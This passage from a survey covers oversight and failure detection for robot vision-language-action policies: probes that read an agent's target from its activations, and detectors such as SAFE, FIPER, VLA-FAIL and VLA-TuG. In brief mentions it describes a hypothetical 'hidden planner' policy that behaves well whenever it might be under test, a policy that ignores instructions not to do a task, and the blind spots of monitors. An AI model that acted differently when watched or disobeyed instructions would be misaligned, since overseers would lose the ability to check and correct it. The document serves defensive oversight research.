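The same method can connect a feature to the demonstrations behind a behaviour. The researchers labelled 81 moments when $\pi_{0.5}$ was recovering from a failed grasp and 25 moments of successful grasping. One block was active in 56 of the recovery moments and none of the successful ones. They then searched DROID, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations, for moments when this block was strongly active, and found them in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. These moments typically lasted about a second.

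To test whether these moments taught the policy to recover, the researchers fine-tuned a new policy from $\pi_{0.5}$'s base model and left the actions around them, 1.38% of all recorded actions, out of the loss. They also trained policies leaving out a similar amount of data selected by other methods. In tests, a person closed the gripper before it reached the object, and the researchers timed how long the policy took to reopen it.

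| Actions left out of the loss | Average time to reopen | Success in normal trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 s | 90% |
| Random | 4.3 s | 100% |
| Chosen with influence functions | 5.7 s | 100% |
| Chosen with the block | 12.9 s | 100% |

These averages come from 15 trials per policy. Elsewhere the paper gives an increase from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, based on five trials. Either way, the delay was much longer than with any other method, and normal performance didn't suffer. But each method had only one training run, and the trials covered only one kind of failed grasp, in which someone closed the gripper by hand.

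For this purpose, the block only has to be active at the right moments, so that engineers can find similar moments in a dataset too large to watch. The policy doesn't have to use the block, because retraining provides the evidence about cause. The experiment made recovery worse to test the method, but an overseer could use the same search to check whether a new dataset contains enough recoveries, or to find demonstrations where an arm passes close to a glass.

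### Reading an agent's target directly

A more ambitious use of activations would be to find out what an agent is trying to achieve. The Internal Target Information proposal starts from the idea that an agent that reliably brings about an outcome must have information about that outcome before it happens. An overseer who could find and interpret this information might learn the target early enough to stop the agent. For the arm that moves cups, this could reveal whether it is trying to reach the red cup or the nearest one before it knocks anything over to do so.

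The direction that restored $\pi_{0.5}$'s task supports part of this idea, because it affected which task the policy carried out, but the researchers already knew the task. If an overseer trains a probe on recordings in which the red cup is always the nearest, "position of the red cup" and "position of the nearest cup" are the same label, so neither the probe nor the demonstrations can be used to tell them apart. A policy may also have no separate representation of a target for a probe to find. It might respond to each image with a learned movement, as a thermostat turns on the heating without representing a warm room.

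The overseer could separate the two labels without running the robot, by editing images so that a blue cup is nearest and checking which cup the probe follows. But the network probably encodes the positions of both cups, so the overseer would still have to change each one and see whether the commands change. The overseer can also read the policy's next chunk of commands for an edited image to see which cup the arm starts to reach for. Reading the target from activations would help most when the choice comes after that chunk, for example if both cups are on the far side of a box and the arm has to go around it first.

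Researchers at Redwood Research, which works on managing risks from AI systems that might act against their developers, have objected that evidence from a model's internals persuades people only when behaviour supports it. The experiments above support this objection. A probe could decode the instruction even when the policy ignored it, and an autoencoder could capture 99.9% of the variance in activations but still ruin the policy. In both cases, researchers found the problem by running the policy. A company whose robot had a perfect test record and one worrying probe reading would have reason to suspect the probe.

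The best reply is that the supporting behaviour doesn't have to come from the dangerous situation itself. Engineers can check a probe in thousands of harmless cases where they can see which cup the arm takes, then use it where a mistake would hurt someone. Suppose 2% of policies follow the nearest cup instead of the red one, and that in such checks the probe flags 90% of those policies and 5% of the rest. The chance that a flagged policy really follows the nearest cup is then

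$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

That wouldn't justify scrapping the policy, but it would easily justify a ten-minute test with a blue cup in front. Internal evidence can help researchers decide what to test next even when it isn't convincing on its own.

This reply is weaker for a policy that behaves well whenever it could be under test, like the hidden planner that Cohen and Hutter discuss. An overseer who waited for such a policy's behaviour to confirm the probe's warning would wait until the harm was done. Engineers could calibrate the probe on policies they had trained to hide a goal, but they wouldn't know whether a goal that arose by accident would look the same in the activations.

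## Warning of failure from internal features

A prediction that the current run will fail is easier to check than a probe for the policy's goal, because every run soon ends in success or failure, while a wrong goal can go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor a policy's activations during a run and raise an alarm if the run seems likely to fail, ideally while the robot can still stop, try again or ask for help.

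### Detection, false alarms and lead time

At each step $t$, a detector turns the activations so far into a failure score $s_t$ and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm, the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs with one, and the lead time is how long before the failure the alarm comes. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more failures, and earlier, but interrupts more runs that would have succeeded.

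Many papers summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of failed from successful runs gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes, so a detector could score 1 even if it only detected failures after they had happened.

Lead time also depends on which moment counts as the failure. Suppose an arm drops a cup at step 100 and the run reaches its time limit at step 300. An alarm at step 150 comes 150 steps before the end of the run but 50 steps after the drop.

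As with the nearest-cup probe, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a share $p$ of all runs fail, and the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of the failures and flags at most a share $\alpha$ of the successes. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, point out that an alarm is then right with a probability of at least

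$$\frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If a detector catches 80% of failures ($\beta = 0.8$) and raises false alarms on 20% of successful runs ($\alpha = 0.2$), then 80% of its alarms are correct for a policy that fails half its runs, but only 17% are correct for one that fails one run in twenty. Researchers often test detectors on policies that fail frequently, and most alarms from the same detector could be false on a reliable robot.

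### A region shared by failures

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) set out to build one failure detector for all of a VLA's tasks, including tasks absent from the detector's training. They ran $\pi_0$-FAST on ten long simulated tasks from LIBERO and plotted its last-layer activations in two dimensions. Activations from failing runs of different tasks fell into the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

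The failure zone may exist simply because the camera images from failed runs looked alike whatever the task. When $\pi_0$-FAST failed at these tasks, its commands usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA, which tended to freeze or shake in place, had many small clusters of failures instead of one zone. On a real arm, where the failures of $\pi_0$-FAST were more varied, the plot did not clearly separate failed runs from successful ones.

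The detector itself does not require a single zone. A small network $g$ turns the activation vector $e_\tau$ at each step into one number, a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Training requires successful and failed runs, but only the outcome of each one, $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success. It minimises

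$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big]$$

This pushes the score towards its maximum, $t$, in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. Every step of a failed run counts as failing, even those before anything went wrong. Another version of the detector replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps.

Because the total can only rise, a fixed threshold might eventually flag any long run. Gu and colleagues use a conformal threshold that changes over time, $\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$. Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful calibration runs at step $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. For example, if the average rises from 2 at step 20 to 4 at step 60, and the margin rises from 1 to 2, the threshold rises from 3 to 6. A score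 of 5 then sets off an alarm at step 20 but not at step 60.

In simulation, the AUROC on tasks left out of training averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative, which measured distances to stored activations. For the real arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks and trained the detector on ten tasks at a time. The AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones, which means that on new tasks the detector gave a successful run a higher failure score than a failed run in more than a third of comparisons. In the failed real runs they illustrate, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

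### Detectors that need no failed runs

Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, and a detector trained on some kinds of failure may miss others. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore train and calibrate their detector, FIPER, on a small set of successful runs. FIPER combines measures of how unfamiliar the observation is and how uncertain the policy's output is.

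One method uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an embedding is. The first, $g$, has fixed random weights. The second, $f$, is trained to reproduce $g$'s outputs on the policy's embeddings from successful runs. The score for an embedding $e$ is $\lVert f(e) - g(e)\rVert^2$, which is small for embeddings like those $f$ was trained on and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

One way to measure indecision is to sample many action chunks for the same observation, sort the actions into bins and calculate the entropy. Variance would be misleading here, because an arm that can pass a box on either side may produce two tight groups of actions that are far apart, which gives a high variance even though there are only two groups. The entropy is 1 bit if the samples split evenly between two bins, and 3 bits if the policy has no clear plan and they spread evenly over eight.

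FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals pass their thresholds, so a new scene alone doesn't trigger it. Römer and colleagues report that it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. The repeated sampling is slow for a large policy. In tests by Gu and colleagues, drawing ten samples instead of one took about 1.5 times as long with $\pi_0$ and 2.2 times as long with $\pi_0$-FAST.

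Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the extra sampling. They measure unfamiliarity with the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a deviation with the usual amount of variation in that direction. After fine-tuning a policy, they run it once over the fine-tuning data. For each position $j$ in the action chunk, they calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ of the last-layer activations. The score for a new observation $o$ is the largest squared distance at any position:

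$$s(o) = \max_j\; \big(f_j(o)-\mu_j\big)^{\top}\big(\Sigma_j+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(f_j(o)-\mu_j\big)$$

Here $f_j(o)$ is the activation vector at position $j$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Ignoring $\lambda$, a deviation of 2 in the first coordinate adds $2^2/2^2 = 1$ to the score, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds $0.5^2/0.1^2 = 25$. Unlike RoboART's score, this one is available throughout the run. Seligmann and colleagues tested policies that build actions from random noise. This noise also affects the activations, so they use the same noise sample for every score.

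They combine this distance with a check on the actions. Because the policy replans before it finishes a chunk, the rest of the old chunk overlaps with the start of the new one. The check averages the difference between the two plans, divides it by the speed of movement, and smooths the result over time, since an occasional change of plan may be justified.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores passes its threshold, while FIPER requires both scores to pass. Suppose two independent scores each catch 80% of failures and flag 10% of successes. Raising an alarm on either score would catch 96% of failures and flag 19% of successes, while requiring both would catch 64% of failures and flag 1% of successes.

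Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. The distance detected failures better when the robot kept repeating a failed attempt, and the action check did better when the robot moved jerkily. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are right) against detection rate, where 1 is perfect. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the combination averaged 0.77 over the six tasks, while the action check alone, which uses no internal features, averaged 0.83. In simulation with the other policy, X-VLA, adding the distance did make alarms earlier. On a scale from 0 for immediate alarms to 1 for missed failures, the average fell from 0.27 to 0.18, with a small loss of precision.

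### Training on the steps before a failure

Podolinsky and colleagues train their failure detector, VLA-TuG, on the steps before each failure and leave out the later ones, because otherwise it might mostly learn what a run looks like after the mistake. VLA-TuG averages the VLA's activations separately for each camera and for the instruction. A recurrent network then outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 3,180 recorded runs, including when and how the failed ones went wrong.

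The main measure is the share of failures with an alarm at or before the labelled time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector whose alarms were unrelated to the outcome would score about 20% or less. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39% and SAFE's recurrent version 30%. On new tasks that used familiar skills, SAFE's simpler version scored 42% and VLA-TuG 40%. On a new real-robot task, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE's recurrent version 25%, not much better than alarms unrelated to the outcome. Training on other parts of the failed runs made early detection worse in simulation, which supports the choice of labels.

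A conformal threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that meets both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. If the calibration runs don't support both limits, the method returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits chosen. In the other experiments, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of these experiments, compared with at most 21% for other calibration methods. Some of this advantage may come from leaving out the experiments without a threshold, since the other methods set a threshold in the harder cases too.

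Knowing the kind of failure could help an overseer choose a response, such as retrying a grasp or stopping at once. Podolinsky and colleagues compare VLA-TuG with a rule that always names the most common kind, averaging accuracy over all kinds. If all ten kinds occur in the test, the rule scores 10%. On new simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's accuracy was up to 79% higher than the rule's, which would be about 18%. On a new real task it was 8% higher, which would be about 11%. In a few demonstrations, pausing the policy after an alarm and moving the gripper towards the right place rescued the run, but the paper doesn't measure how often this works.

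### Explaining an alarm with sparse features

A failure score alone doesn't show what went wrong. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split OpenVLA's activations into 2,048 features, then predicted each run's outcome from the features' averages over the last 40 steps. They defined lead time relative to a point of no return, which they found by restoring saved states from simulated runs and letting the policy continue from each one. After this point, the policy succeeded in at most 10% of the continuations.

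With a low threshold, 88% of failures set off an alarm before the point of no return, with a median lead of 190 steps, but 64% of successful runs also set off an alarm. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms to 14% of successful runs, but only 33% of failures then had an alarm in time, and the median lead fell to 70 steps.

Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. The feature was typically active while the arm stayed almost still near its target. These runs came from four tasks, so the feature doesn't just identify one difficult task. Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe features from video clips, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the features' activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. One description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored only 0.42.

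Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, name the features before using them in a detector. A feature gets a name such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" only if that fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in runs outside the naming data. The detector keeps a record $z_t$ of which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. Its score $s_t$ is a weighted sum, so its difference from the average score in successful runs, $\bar s$, splits exactly into one term per entry:

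$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar z_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of entry $j$ and $\bar z_j$ is the entry's average value in successful runs. Suppose the entry for "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and averages 0.6 in successful runs. If the entry is 0 now, it adds 1.2 to the score. If "gripper closing next" is also active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the explanation is that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

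The sum explains exactly why the alarm was raised, but not necessarily why the policy failed. A language model used this record to write a note about each alarm. With OpenVLA, the notes identified the right kind of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule that used the same record. When a real robot had to put a pot and its lid on a stove, the notes were right in only 3 of 8 cases, partly because features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it.

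The named features detected failures about as accurately as the full activations. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991 with the named features and 0.988 with the full activations. But the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. With OpenVLA, only 7 to 21% of alarms came before the failure began.

### How the results compare

The detectors were tested in different ways, so their figures can't be used to rank them. FIPER is absent because the comparison above gives no rates for it.

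| Detector | Test | Real robot | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | New tasks in four simulated settings | No | AUROC 0.78 | In one setting, 40% of failures flagged after the first step |
| Gu and colleagues | New tasks, $\pi_0$-FAST | Yes | AUROC 0.64 | In the examples shown, after freezing or slipping |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Six tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Yes | Precision-recall area 0.77 | 0.31 (0 is immediate, 1 is missed) |
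| Seligmann and colleagues | Six tasks, X-VLA | Yes | Precision-recall area 0.94 | 0.19 on the same scale |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | New skills | No | 39% of failures, averaged over 0–40% false alarms | At or before the labelled failure |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | New task | Yes | 26% of failures, averaged in the same way | At or before the labelled failure |
| Rogers and colleagues | LIBERO, OpenVLA, middle threshold | No | 55% of failures, 25% false alarms | Median 160 steps before the point of no return |
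| Ahmed and colleagues | Four LIBERO tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | No | 99% of failures, 3% false alarms | Median 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Pot and lid on a stove, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Yes | 8 of 11 failures, one false alarm | Median 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |

The stove result is less of an early warning than it seems, because the operator typically stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong.

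### Coming failure, difficult scenes and elapsed time

In LIBERO, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so a detector could separate the two perfectly by counting steps. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing scores at the step where each task's shortest run ended. On the real arm, every run of a task had the same length.

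Ahmed and colleagues compared their detector with a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The rule's alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the detector's came 10 to 28 steps after. But they also labelled a training run as failing once it fell far enough behind the usual schedule, so the detector may still partly measure lateness, which is a useful sign that a robot is stuck but not that a glass is about to fall.

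A very high AUROC can also come from an easy comparison. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the last steps before a failure from earlier ones. Within failed runs, its AUROC was 0.972, but the test runs had the same tasks and starting states as the training runs. The last steps before a failure also tend to come late in a run, so a predictor that used only elapsed time could do well at this comparison. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separating recorded steps, not as predicting failure in new runs.

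In one test, the alarm threshold was set so that 5% of steps in normal runs would exceed it. The alarm went off an average of 3.3 times per normal run. In a run of 300 steps, 5% is 15 steps, so a threshold that few steps exceed can still interrupt nearly every run.

Some detectors may recognise difficult tasks or scenes instead of mistakes. SAFE flagged 40% of $\pi_0$-FAST's simulated failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. In Rogers and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs of one task and 12% of another. Their predictor used activations from the start of the network, averaged over the image, so it could have gained accuracy just by recognising the task. A warning that a scene is difficult is still useful, but it is closer to RoboART's forecast than to detecting a developing mistake.

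To separate the two, researchers could restart a simulated run many times from a state where the policy succeeds about half the time. Every continuation would have the same task, scene and elapsed time. If the score rose before any visible mistake in the continuations that later failed, that would be good evidence that the score detects a coming failure.

### New tasks, cameras and policies

Distances between activations can be especially misleading on new tasks. In Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments, one detector used Mahalanobis distance to compare each step with successful and failed training steps. Averaged over false alarm rates up to 40%, it caught 71% of failures in time on familiar tasks but only 16% when the task required a new skill, which is below the 20% expected from alarms unrelated to the outcome. The new tasks probably moved the activations away from both groups of stored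 examples.

The guarantee on false alarms is also weaker on new tasks, because it depends on new successful runs resembling those used for calibration. On three of five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than its threshold was meant to allow.

The evidence on new camera views comes from simulation. Mahato and Ren tested their probe, which they had trained on blocked images, on images shifted sideways or vertically, and its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. They also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours, although OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal images. That difference is surprising enough to suggest a problem with the colour runs or their labels.

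A detector trained on one policy also can't be reused directly on another, because activations don't have the same meaning in different networks. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors even for two versions of the same policy that controlled different robots. Training takes under a minute for SAFE and about seven seconds for VLA-TuG, but someone still has to collect and label runs of the new policy. An overseer should at least recalibrate the detector after each round of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also changes the activations.

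### When the policy looks normal

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores an instruction. The frozen arms in Cowling's trials are a likely example. The training demonstrations included idle frames, so the activations of a motionless arm would be close to the training data, and successive plans to stay still would agree. Both of VLA-FAIL's scores could therefore stay low throughout the run. FIPER would probably miss it too, because the observation is familiar and the policy's uncertainty is low.

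These detectors could miss an arm that has learned to take the nearest cup instead of the red one, as RoboART would, because the arm's activations may look normal. A detector trained on failed runs could learn to recognise this mistake, but only if the training runs include examples of it labelled as failures and the activations encode both the cup's colour and the instruction.

For such failures, the overseer needs a separate check on whether the robot is doing what it was supposed to do. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that assesses progress from the camera images. It could detect that the arm is holding the wrong cup, although possibly too late to prevent harm. An overseer can also measure how often a detector misses competent mistakes by running it on cases where the policy is known to disobey. In Grant and colleagues' tests, for example, $\pi_{0.5}$ ignored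 instructions not to do a task. A detector that raised no alarm in those runs would offer little protection against a robot that ignores its instructions.
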